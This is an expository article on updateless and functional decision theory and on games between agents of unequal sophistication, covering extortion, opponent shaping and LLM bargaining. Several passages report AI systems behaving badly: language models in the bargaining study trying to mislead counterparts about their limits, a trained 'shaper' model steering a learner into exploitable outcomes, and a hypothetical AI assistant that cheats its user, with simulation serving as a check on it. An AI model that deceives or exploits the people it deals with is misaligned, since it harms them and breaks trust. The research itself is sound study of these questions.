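Dai argued that B goes wrong by treating the cheating as a fact that B's choice can no longer affect. If A can predict B, A is less likely to cheat when B would punish it. An updateless B compares its two policies as if A had not yet moved. A policy of punishing gets B 0, because A foresees it and stays honest, while a policy of forgiving gets −2. So B punishes, and it needs no contract or public vow because anyone who can predict B will find out that it punishes cheats.

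The deterrent depends on how accurately A predicts B. If A forecasts B correctly with probability q, B loses an average of 3(1 − q) with a policy of punishing and 2q with a policy of forgiving, so punishing is better only if q is above 60 percent. Suppose instead that a share r of players cheat whatever they foresee, while the rest predict B perfectly. B then loses an average of 3r by punishing, which is better than losing 2 every time if r is below two-thirds. An updateless B whose prior puts r below that threshold will sometimes punish players it could not have deterred.

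Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which predates UDT, can handle the hitchhiker problem but has trouble with this game. An agent that follows it does update on what it sees, so once A has cheated, B may conclude that its belief about A was mistaken and see no reason to punish.

Dai also saw a difficulty with his own solution. A can reason as B does and decide to cheat no matter what it predicts, expecting B to foresee this and realize that punishing is pointless. The game has one Nash equilibrium in which A is honest and B would punish cheating, and another in which A always cheats and B never punishes. Selten's test would leave only the second. Updateless players don't use that test, so both equilibria remain, as if the players were moving at the same time. Dai said that he and others were still trying to work out what should replace the test.

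### Judging acts and judging policies

Many philosophers accept these calculations but deny that they show which choice is rational. They have mainly criticized a close relative of UDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under this theory, an agent should treat its choice as the output of a function and ask what would follow if that function had a different output. Other people's predictions of the agent can depend on the same function.

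*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) objects that functional decision theory violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what each option will lead to, you should take the best one. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and left it out otherwise. She made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying she predicted Right.

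According to MacAskill, functional decision theory tells you to take Left and burn to death. As a policy, taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, while taking Right always costs $100, so Left is better unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to you. But once you see the bomb, you know that taking Left will kill you. Taking it anyway violates the principle that you should choose the best outcome when you know what each option leads to. An Alice who keeps driving straight after seeing Bob dare violates the same principle.

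MacAskill thinks the two sides are answering different questions. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. Checkmate is the criterion for winning at chess, but a player who thought about nothing else would play badly. Causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for acts, and in his view the case for functional decision theory is about which procedure is best to have. The answer depends on the world, since it would be better to have a different procedure if people burned functional decision theorists at the stake. He suggests using causal decision theory to judge both acts and procedures. It can then be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is each player's best response whatever the other does, and also right to become someone who cooperates, if others can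 tell what sort of person you are.

Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a related case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A predictor puts $1 million in a large transparent box only if she foresees that you will leave behind a small box containing $1,000. Nearly everyone who leaves the small box gets rich, but Schwarz still thinks they choose irrationally, because each of them could have had $1,000 more.

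Daniel Herrmann, a decision theorist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, also thinks that updateless and updateful theories address separate questions, according to the AI researcher Abram Demski, who has discussed it with him. Cole Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* goes further, separating theories of the best action, the best policy for an agent whose policy may leak out, and the best agent to build. Wyeth adds that a predictor that simulates the agent can give even a causal agent a reason to cooperate, because the agent might be the simulation, but that this reason disappears if the predictor reads the agent's neurons instead.

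If this is right, the two sides have little to disagree about. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) proposes reconciling them in roughly this way, by keeping the updateless recommendations but describing them as a way of cooperating with one's past self.

The sides would still act differently in some cases. A causal agent that could rewrite itself today would become one that pays future Omegas, because the rewrite would influence their predictions. But it would not pay an Omega that made its prediction yesterday, whereas an updateless agent would pay in both cases.

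### Demski's reply

Demski first answered MacAskill in a comment on the critique. He said that "UDT gets the most utility" has a clear meaning, namely that its policies have the highest expected utility according to the agent's own prior. MacAskill objected that if your prior says you prefer avocado sandwiches, but you have since tasted both that and hummus and prefer hummus, you shouldn't choose avocado because of your prior. Demski replied that the best policy by that same prior is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer, so an updateless agent would choose hummus too.

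Demski argued that a decision problem must come with some account of how agents get into it. In the bomb problem, the predictor is almost never wrong, so an agent that takes Left will almost never find a bomb there. He thinks it is fair to count all the cases without a bomb when judging the agent.

Demski's *Coherent Care*, posted on LessWrong on 27 February 2026, turns this reply into a general argument. MacAskill describes an agent with certain beliefs and a set of available actions, which Demski calls a decision point. A decision procedure takes any decision point and returns an action. A decision problem, as Demski defines it, takes a procedure and returns what happens when that procedure is put into the situation. The outcome can depend on what the procedure would return at several decision points, including some that never arise. For example, Omega works out what you would do on tails.

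This definition lets us check whether the agent is given a correct description of its problem. In one well-known problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, smoking itself is harmless, and the agent learns that smokers get cancer more often. A causal agent that enjoys smoking will smoke whether or not it has the lesion. Smoking is therefore not correlated with cancer among such agents, and the statistics they are given are wrong for them. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the agent's expectations match what happens. He thinks it is unfair to criticize a procedure for how it handles a problem that is miscalibrated for it.

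The mugging is easier to set up because any procedure can be put in it, whether it pays or refuses. Procedures that pay gain $450 on average, and those that refuse gain nothing. If decision theories are supposed to recommend procedures that do well in decision problems, then paying is the better answer, and no separate evaluation of the act favors refusing.

Demski acknowledges that much depends on what counts as calibrated. The definition he prefers lets Omega ask what an agent would do on seeing tails even if the coin landed heads. A stricter definition requires an agent's beliefs to be accurate every time its decision is used in the problem, so an agent that exists only in Omega's imagination has to know that it might be imaginary. That agent could then find a reason to pay while updating in the normal way, much as Wyeth's causal agent does. Demski chooses the first definition because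 it seems to cover more problems, but he says he could be persuaded that the two are equally general.

MacAskill could also reject the starting point that a decision problem is a test of procedures. Defining it that way doesn't refute him, because he can agree that procedures that take Left do better on average and still say that this particular person, looking at the bomb, should take Right.

Demski makes a second argument against that reply. He sees an agent as a collection of parts with a shared purpose, like an animal's heart and teeth, and thinks good advice shouldn't set those parts against each other. If you would want your later self to pay Omega, and your later self refuses, you are working against yourself. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) used several versions of UDT to look for conditions under which agents keep their properties over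 time.

But Demski allows an exception for an agent that cares only about the real world and treats the coin's result as part of what determines which world it should care about. Such an agent could refuse Omega without internal conflict. Demski says he has not fully worked this out. If the exception holds, whether to be updateless depends partly on what an agent values, and someone who doesn't care about the version of herself that saw heads may have no reason to pay.

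He also concedes that an updateless agent needs a prior in addition to its current beliefs, whereas causal and evidential decision theory need only current beliefs (plus causal information, in the causal case). The decision problem doesn't provide this prior, so the agent has to supply its own, which may be a bad one. UDT defines a best procedure for any given problem that is calibrated in his preferred sense, but no single procedure is best for all such problems.

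In the mugging, a policy of paying would lose money on average if the agent's prior gave heads a probability below 1 in 11. The prior also has to cover whom the agent might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who asks for nothing and rewards people who would have refused Omega. If No-mega also pays $1,000 and the coin is fair, the agent should be willing to pay Omega only if its prior gave less than about a 31 percent chance that, of the two, it would meet No-mega. Even after meeting Omega, the agent has to take No-mega into account, because it still judges its policy by the prior.

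Demski thinks the drawback is minor for agents that have a built-in prior. It is more serious for agents whose basic concepts change over time, since they may face possibilities missing from their prior. It is also unclear which mathematical truths a prior should already include.

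## When the better-informed player loses: opponents of unequal sophistication, 2010 to 2026

Dai's rule stops an agent from updating on what it observes, but the agent can still update on what it works out by reasoning. It can reason for as long as it likes before it picks a policy, and if its opponent is simple enough, it may work out exactly what the opponent will do. It can then respond to that conclusion, much as an updateful driver responds after watching Bob dare, and an opponent who expects this can take advantage of it.

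### Agent Simulates Predictor

The computer scientist Gary Drescher found an example in a variant of Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's original problem works like Schwarz's example, except that the large box is closed. It holds $1 million only if the predictor foresaw that you would leave behind the small box, which contains $1,000. An updateless agent takes only the closed box.

In Drescher's variant, called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. It knows only that the agent follows UDT and is able to simulate the predictor. This is enough to cost the agent the million:

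1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns its forecast.
2. The agent now treats the forecast as settled, so it concludes that the closed box holds the same amount whatever it does.
3. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, because steps 2 and 3 are the same for either forecast. It forecasts two boxes and leaves the closed box empty.

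The agent gets $1,000. Its simulation and the forecast were both accurate. As Drescher pointed out, the agent would do better with a decision theory that takes one box here and is simple enough for the predictor to see that it will.

Vladimir Slepnev wrote about the problem in 2011 and later modelled it formally. An Alignment Forum post, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, works through two versions in which both sides choose by searching for proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the much stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about such programs is true.

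In the first version, the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000. It takes the first action it finds. The predictor uses ZFC but can only search proofs up to a certain length. If the predictor forecasts one box, the agent can verify this by running the predictor and so prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the predictor forecasts two, the best result the agent can prove is $1,000 from taking both. The agent takes both in either case, and because ZFC has a short proof of this, the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

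The second version swaps the proof systems. The predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length. The agent has a short proof that the predictor will forecast one box if and only if the agent takes one box. It can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1 million, and it can't prove that anything yields more, so it takes one box and gets the $1 million.

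The agent in the second version can search fewer proofs, but it can prove that the forecast depends on its own choice, while the agent in the first version only has the forecast. A commenter on the post suggests that the first agent may be right to take both boxes, since its axioms don't establish that the predictor's reasoning is consistent. But the commenter is worried that this agent can prove that taking one box would yield nothing. This conclusion is strange because the predictor would have put the million there if the agent were the kind that takes one box.

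### Chicken against a driver who never swerves

The same problem arises in Chicken. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) observed that an updateless agent can bully updateful opponents in this game because they must respond to whatever policy it chooses. Readers discussed in the comments whether a simple opponent could bully the updateless agent instead.

One commenter proposed a precise version of the agent. For each action, it finds the highest payoff that it can prove the action guarantees, and then it takes the action with the best guarantee. If Alice is this agent, her choice depends on what she can prove about Bob:

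| What Alice can prove | Guarantee if she dares | Guarantee if she swerves | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Bob | −10 | −1 | Swerve |
| Bob will dare | −10 | −1 | Swerve |
| Bob will swerve | 0 | −0.5 | Dare |

Alice swerves unless she can prove that Bob will swerve. When she plays against a copy of herself, both swerve and get −0.5 each, though neither can prove that the other will swerve. If Bob's program is the single instruction "dare", Alice proves that he will dare, so she swerves and he gets the best payoff in the game.

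The commenter thought this was harmless. If Bob is simply reckless, he will dare no matter what Alice is like, so she should swerve. But if he was once a clever driver who made himself reckless because he foresaw that she would swerve, a policy of crashing into such drivers would have kept him from becoming reckless.

Another commenter asked what a human should do against this agent if it had vastly more computing power and could simulate the human's decision. This commenter wouldn't swerve, because the agent would find that out and swerve itself. Nothing in its search for proofs would lead it to crash on purpose to deter people who reason this way. The first commenter conceded the point and explained that a human who assumes arithmetic is consistent can predict the agent better than it can predict itself, so "it swerves while I don't".

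To deter such a driver, Alice would have to avoid updating on what she had proved about him. Researchers call this logical updatelessness and don't know how to do it in general. The discussion also noted that thinking for a long time can hurt a player even when nobody exploits it, because the player may become too hard to predict for anyone to cooperate with it or give way to it.

A third view in the thread was that multiplayer games have no best player, because which player does best depends on who else is playing. The driver who always dares beats Alice but crashes when he meets a copy of himself, while two Alices get −0.5. Someone added that there is no best player whenever a game has several equilibria and the players may be aiming for different ones.

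### When it helps to be able to simulate an opponent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) uses ordinary game theory to model a player who can simulate her opponent. In any two-player game, she can give up c units of payoff to learn the other player's action before choosing her own. If she simulates, she always best-responds to what she learns. The other player knows she has this option but can't tell whether she has used it.

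In their main example, the option to simulate helps both sides. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If Bobble is honest, each of them makes $25,000. If it cheats, it takes the whole $150,000, so Alice doesn't hire it. If Bobble shares some of its source code, however, Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000 to find out whether it would cheat. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, while without simulation both would have gained nothing.

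Alice simulates just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cheating and honesty, and that frequency doesn't depend on what simulation costs her. If the price fell to $3,500, she would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would cheat only 3.5 percent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever mistrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They define that condition as both players being better off if the simulated player could commit openly.

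In other games, the option hurts the player who has it. In this one, Alice picks a row and can simulate Bob, who picks a column:

| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob plays Left, which is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice's best response is Down, which gives her 2 and Bob 1. If Bob expects Alice to simulate him, he expects her to best-respond to whichever column he chooses. Left would lead to Down and give him 1, while Right would lead to Up and give him 2. So he plays Right, and Alice's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

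Alice can decline to simulate Bob, but she can't easily convince him that she will, because once he has chosen, she can only gain by simulating him. When simulation is free, the original outcome survives as a second equilibrium, but it would disappear if someone paid Alice even a little to simulate.

Chicken works similarly. If Alice is paid to simulate Bob, he becomes the leader and dares, and she swerves. That rules out both the equilibrium she prefers and the one in which the drivers choose at random. With the payoffs used here, she gets −1, instead of 0 in her preferred equilibrium or about −0.53 in the random one. At best, simulating Bob leaves her no worse off, because she would have given way to him anyway. Kovařík and colleagues also consider games of this type in which the random equilibrium is worse for both players than giving way, and in those games simulation can benefit even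 the simulator.

Simulation can also hurt both players. In another example, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One then locks his profits behind a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it and steal them, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. If she can easily simulate his choice of password, she will steal the money. He expects this and refuses to start the business. But when the players' interests are completely opposed, as in a game where one tries to guess the other's number, the ability to simulate never hurts the simulator, because there is no mutually acceptable outcome for the other player to steer her toward.

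Kovařík and colleagues found that it is computationally hard, in general, to determine whether simulation would benefit both players. Their results also depend on the simulator always best-responding. If Alice could visibly commit to crashing into daring drivers, simulating Bob would no longer make her his follower.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a simple strategy can exploit an opponent who is very good at learning. In each round of their game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

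Alice can guarantee that her average gain over the mutual defection payoff of 1 is three times Bob's, whatever he does. She only has to remember the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that Alice cooperates next | Change from her previous move | Her gain over 1, minus three times Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
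| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game this column must average zero, because Alice can't keep increasing or decreasing her cooperation forever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the number in the same row of the third column, so the last column must average zero too, which is only possible if Alice's average gain is three times Bob's.

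Bob's best response is to cooperate in every round. Alice then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives her 41/11, or about 3.73, and gives him 21/11, or about 1.91. If he always defects to punish her, both get 1. Alice could demand a larger multiple, but her score can never exceed about 4.33. As the multiple grows, Bob's best score falls toward 1, so he has less reason to cooperate.

A longer memory doesn't help Bob. Press and Dyson prove that for any long-memory strategy, there is one that remembers no more than Alice does and produces the same scores against her. They also simulated opponents who made a series of small changes to their strategies, each raising their own score. With a multiple of five, every opponent ended up cooperating fully, and Alice scored 3.94 while the opponent scored 1.59.

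Bob might do better if Alice cares about his reaction. If he thinks she could change her strategy, he can refuse to cooperate until she lowers her demand. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. But if Alice has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", his refusal only hurts them both.

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles. They asked what happens if Bob's strategy is fixed and Alice looks for the most profitable multiple to demand. For example, Bob can choose a generous strategy which ensures that whenever Alice averages less than the 3 points available from mutual cooperation, he falls short by twice as much. Combining his rule with hers determines both scores:

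| Multiple that Alice demands | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal gains) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

When Alice demands more, she still scores higher than Bob, but lower than she would by being fair. If she cares about her own score, she stops extorting him. Chen and Fu call strategies with this effect "unbending" and describe several families of them. They also show that even if Bob doesn't resist, extortion can leave Alice with less than Bob when the payoff for cooperating alone is low enough.

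Human players often resist extortion. According to Chen and Fu, people who lost to fixed computer extortioners in earlier experiments cooperated much less than they could have, which lowered both sides' payoffs. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than they would have gotten from mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's account, because resisting a program that can't learn won't change how it plays.

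Extortioners also do badly against each other, because two of them end up defecting forever and get 1 each. This is one reason to expect that extortionate strategies are powerful one on one but don't take over evolving populations, as *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work.

### Steering an opponent that learns

Computer scientists have asked how much a player can gain from an opponent who uses a standard learning algorithm. A learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

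Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player who knows the game can earn at least about as much per round against a no-regret learner as a leader would earn by committing openly. Their proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is redundant and relies on the learner's no-regret guarantee. Suppose Alice dares in every round of Chicken. Each time Bob also dares, he gets −10 instead of the −1 he would get by swerving, which adds 9 to his regret. A no-regret learner can make this mistake in only a vanishing share of rounds, so Alice's average payoff approaches 0. Unlike the opponents in Levine and Fudenberg's reputation model, Bob doesn't need beliefs about what type of driver Alice is.

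In some games, Alice can do even better than a leader. Deng and colleagues give an example against "mean-based" learners, which nearly always choose whichever action would have earned the most so far. Many popular algorithms are mean-based. Here is their game with one small payoff set to 0.01. Alice chooses the row and Bob, the learner, chooses the column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
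| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Alice wants to play Bottom while Bob plays Right, which would give her 2. But if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, his best response is Middle, and she gets −2. If she plays it half the time or less, she can't average more than 0. A leader therefore earns 0 at best.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and Alice plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. After 500 rounds, Left would have earned Bob 5 points, Right 0, and Middle −500. He has been playing Left. Once Alice switches, Left loses a point per round, and its total falls below Right's after about five rounds. Middle is now his best response, but its total starts at −500 and doesn't reach Right's until the end of the game. So Bob plays Right for almost all of the second half, and Alice earns about 990 points, or nearly 1 per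 round.

Bob ends up with about 0 points. No single action would have earned him more over the whole game, so his algorithm's guarantee holds, but he could have earned almost 500 points if he had noticed that Alice had changed her behavior.

Deng and colleagues identify three situations in which this trick can't work: when the players' interests are completely opposed, when the learner has only two actions, and when the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. Under that standard, Bob also asks whether he would have done better by playing something else every time he played Right. Each driver in Chicken has only two actions, so a driver facing a no-regret learner can earn a leader's payoff but no more.

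Two later papers describe other obstacles. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the steering player earns strictly less than a leader would. The learners may settle into joint behavior that isn't a Nash equilibrium, and the steering player's guarantee has to allow for this. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) considers a player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs and must find the right commitment by experiment. In one of its examples, this takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is mean-based. Far fewer rounds are enough against a learner with no swap regret, even though that learner is harder to exploit.

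### Algorithms that anticipate an opponent's learning

Machine learning researchers have built agents that learn to steer other agents. Ordinary learning agents treat each other as fixed parts of the environment, and they reliably end up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an algorithm called LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Suppose the numbers θ₁ and θ₂ describe Alice's and Bob's current policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is Alice's expected payoff. If Alice is an ordinary learner, she adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. If she uses LOLA, she instead adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change Bob is about to make to his policy. Because Bob adapts to Alice, Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, and she takes this into account. When two LOLA agents played the repeated prisoner's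 dilemma, they learned tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reviews LOLA's weaknesses: it requires knowledge of how the opponent learns, relies on noisy calculations, and looks only one learning step ahead. M-FOS, a 2022 method, avoids these problems by treating the opponent's whole learning process as a larger game. One part of the agent plays the individual rounds, while another learns from experience how the agent's play changes the opponent over many updates. M-FOS beat LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. SHAPER, a 2024 method, combined the two parts into a single network with a memory.

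Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, using Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. One copy of the model is an ordinary learner that updates after every 20 rounds. The other copy, the "shaper", receives a running count of how often each outcome has occurred and updates only after the learner has updated five times. The shaper is therefore rewarded for how its behavior affects the learner over 100 rounds, while the learner is rewarded only for its results in the current 20.

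When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. In Chicken, they settled into one of the two equilibria in which one driver gives way, and chance determined which. When a shaper replaced one of the learners, it led the other to outcomes that the shaper could exploit, both in these games and in a third where the players' interests were completely opposed. In games where both players could gain by coordinating, shaping increased their combined payoff.

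The shaper won because it understood its opponent better. Like a leader, it used that knowledge to choose a policy that the learner would adapt to, rather than to best-respond in each round, so its win only seems to contradict the lesson from Agent Simulates Predictor.

### When both players choose how to learn

All of these results involve an opponent who fails to plan ahead. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) criticizes earlier work for assuming such an opponent. Many papers had shown that an uninformed player can learn to earn a leader's payoff, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suspected that these results depended mostly on the other player responding without thinking about the future.

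In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, chance selects a game, which two players then repeat many times. Each player gets a private signal that reveals the true payoffs with some probability and is otherwise uninformative. Before play begins, each player chooses a learning algorithm. The researchers look for pairs of algorithms that are best responses to each other.

If one player knows the game for certain, she keeps her advantage. There is always an equilibrium in which she earns a leader's payoff, and in some cases there is none in which the less-informed player earns his own leader's payoff. Sometimes this is because her actions never reveal enough about the payoffs. In other cases he could learn the game from her actions, but if he were going to use that knowledge to become the leader, she would instead choose an algorithm whose actions don't reveal the game.

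If neither player is certain of the payoffs, the one with the worse signal can do better. In some games, that player earns a leader's payoff and his better-informed opponent can't. This happens when the structure of the game lets him identify the payoffs faster, so that he soon knows more than his opponent.

These findings limit what one can conclude from the examples in which knowledge hurts. Knowing the payoffs better is an advantage when both players plan ahead, since the better-informed player can see which commitments are worth making. The losing agents in Drescher's problem and in Chicken instead knew their opponent's move, and the opponent could count on them to respond to it.

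### Language models that bargain

An experiment from May 2026 seems at first to show that ignorance helps. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and the gap between them is the surplus to be shared. In each of up to six rounds, both make an offer and send a message at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

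In some trials, both sides knew both limits, and they split the surplus roughly equally. In others, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range that its opponent's came from. Standard theory predicts that the informed side will then get most of the surplus. With all five models, the uninformed side got most of it:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
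|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

For example, if a seller would accept $1.50 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2.50, an equal split sets the price at $2.00. Based on the average for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an uninformed buyer would pay about $1.80 and an uninformed seller would get about $2.18.

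Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side gave ground. This resembles Alice swerving because she knows Bob will dare. The informed models also tried to mislead their opponents about their limits, but this gained them little.

The similarity is limited, though. The uninformed models lacked information about their opponent's limit, not about its policy, and they hadn't chosen to be ignorant in order to influence anyone. The informed models also had no good reason to concede, because an opening offer isn't a commitment and an informed seller could have held out for more.

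A second experiment suggests that the informed models were bargaining badly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as an informed buyer against an uninformed seller that didn't learn. Its share of the surplus rose by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When they tested the same buyers under other information conditions, the gains were between 10 and 22 points. Some of the difference may be because the buyers had trained only in the first condition, but an informed buyer clearly had a lot to gain by conceding less. When they instead trained a single model to play both roles against itself, prices shifted in the seller's favor, the two sides reached fewer deals, and their combined payoff fell by as much as 14 percent of the surplus.

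### What the weaker side needs

A simple driver beats a sophisticated one only if the sophisticated driver finds out what the simple one will do and adapts to it. Suppose Bob always dares. As before, daring is worth the risk of a crash only if Alice swerves more than 90 percent of the time. If Alice reads his policy correctly 95 percent of the time, swerves in 94 percent of those cases, and dares otherwise, she swerves only about 89 percent of the time, and Bob would have done better to swerve.

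Bob's simplicity helps him meet the first requirement, since a program that consists only of "dare" is easy to read. A more complicated Bob might be just as stubborn but crash because Alice couldn't tell that he would dare.

The second requirement is up to Alice. In the discussion of his essay, Demski questioned the usual assumption that a player who knows the other's strategy must best-respond to it. If the opponent will best-respond, it makes more sense to choose one's whole pattern of responses for its effect on him. Alice could decide to crash into anyone who dares because he expects her to swerve. But Demski added that the players can't both do this, or each will again be trying to make the other adapt.

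Alice's threat also works only if Bob can predict her. If he is too simple to consider what she will do, the threat can't influence him, and carrying it out lowers her payoff from −1 to −10 and gains her nothing. A Bob who was always reckless and a calculating Bob who made himself reckless may now be running exactly the same program, in which case Alice can't tell them apart by reading it.

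## Whether to update on one's own reasoning, 2016 to 2025

Alice can deter a driver who made himself reckless on purpose only if her choice doesn't depend on what she has proved about him. Researchers trying to design an agent that can disregard its own conclusions often start with a simpler case, in which the agent must disregard a digit of pi.

### Omega's bet with a digit of pi

You probably don't know whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, but you could find out with a long enough computation, without observing anything new. This is called logical uncertainty. Uncertainty about a coin toss is different, because both results are consistent with everything you know, so thinking alone can't tell you which one occurred. The standard theories of rational choice leave out logical uncertainty by assuming that an agent already knows every mathematical truth.

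Suppose Omega plays its game with this digit instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $100. If it is even, Omega pays you $1,000, provided it predicts that you would hand over the $100 if the digit were odd. (Omega can ask you for a random position before it explains the game, to show that it hasn't picked a digit it knows to be odd.) You think even and odd are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $450, as it was with the coin. But if you compute the digit, find that it is odd and act on that result, you will refuse to pay, and Omega gives nothing to people who would refuse.

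You could protect the $450 by never letting your choices depend on the digit. But the AI researcher Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on this problem, points out that you would then lose any other benefit of knowing the digit, such as winning a quiz show prize for naming its parity.

| How you use the digit | Omega's bet | Average total with a $500 quiz prize | Average total with a $2,000 quiz prize |
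|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it everywhere | $450 | $700 | $1,450 |
| Use it everywhere | $0 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Use it only in the quiz | $450 | $950 | $2,450 |

Ignoring the digit everywhere is better than using it everywhere if the quiz prize is below $900. The third policy is better than both, and Soto agrees that an agent could adopt it if it knew exactly which situations were coming. The agent could even compute the digit for the quiz and then forget it. But an agent rarely knows what situations it will face or which facts will help, so it can't write all the right exceptions in advance.

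The digit also makes it harder to say what Omega is predicting. Omega can run a copy of you and show it the other result of a coin toss, but a copy shown the wrong parity could compute the digit and discover the mistake. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one participant expected that an agent in the imagined case where the digit is odd would eventually find it to be odd, but it is hard to say what the rest of that agent's mathematics would look like. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor argues in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* that there is no objective fact about what you would believe if the digits of pi were different.

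### Probabilities for unproved statements

Dai's formula needs probabilities for mathematical claims, but Dai had not said how to get them. In 2016, a team that included Scott Garrabrant published a method for assigning them, the logical inductor.

A logical inductor works like a betting market. For each mathematical statement there is a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the contract's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs, and the inductor sets prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a trader detects a pattern that the prices don't reflect, it can profit from it, so over time the prices have to reflect the pattern.

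*Logical induction incomplete* explains that a logical inductor's market uses the output of a program that proves theorems. Statements with a proof get a probability of 1, statements with a disproof get 0, and the market prices the rest. A logical inductor learns to give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of about 10 percent long before it can compute that digit, which makes an even digit about 50 percent likely.

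Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones, which is sensible because the later beliefs draw on more proofs. But this doesn't help with Omega's bet. If the digit is odd, the later beliefs will assign probability 1 to its being odd, and an agent that acts on them will refuse to pay.

In *Universal Inductors*, written soon after the 2016 paper, Garrabrant tried to find a version of Dai's theory that was updateless about logic too. His first idea was to have the agent start with beliefs about which axioms hold, before it has seen any of them. *A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors* explains that this doesn't work because the agent becomes updateless about which mathematical theory it lives in but still updates on the results of computations.

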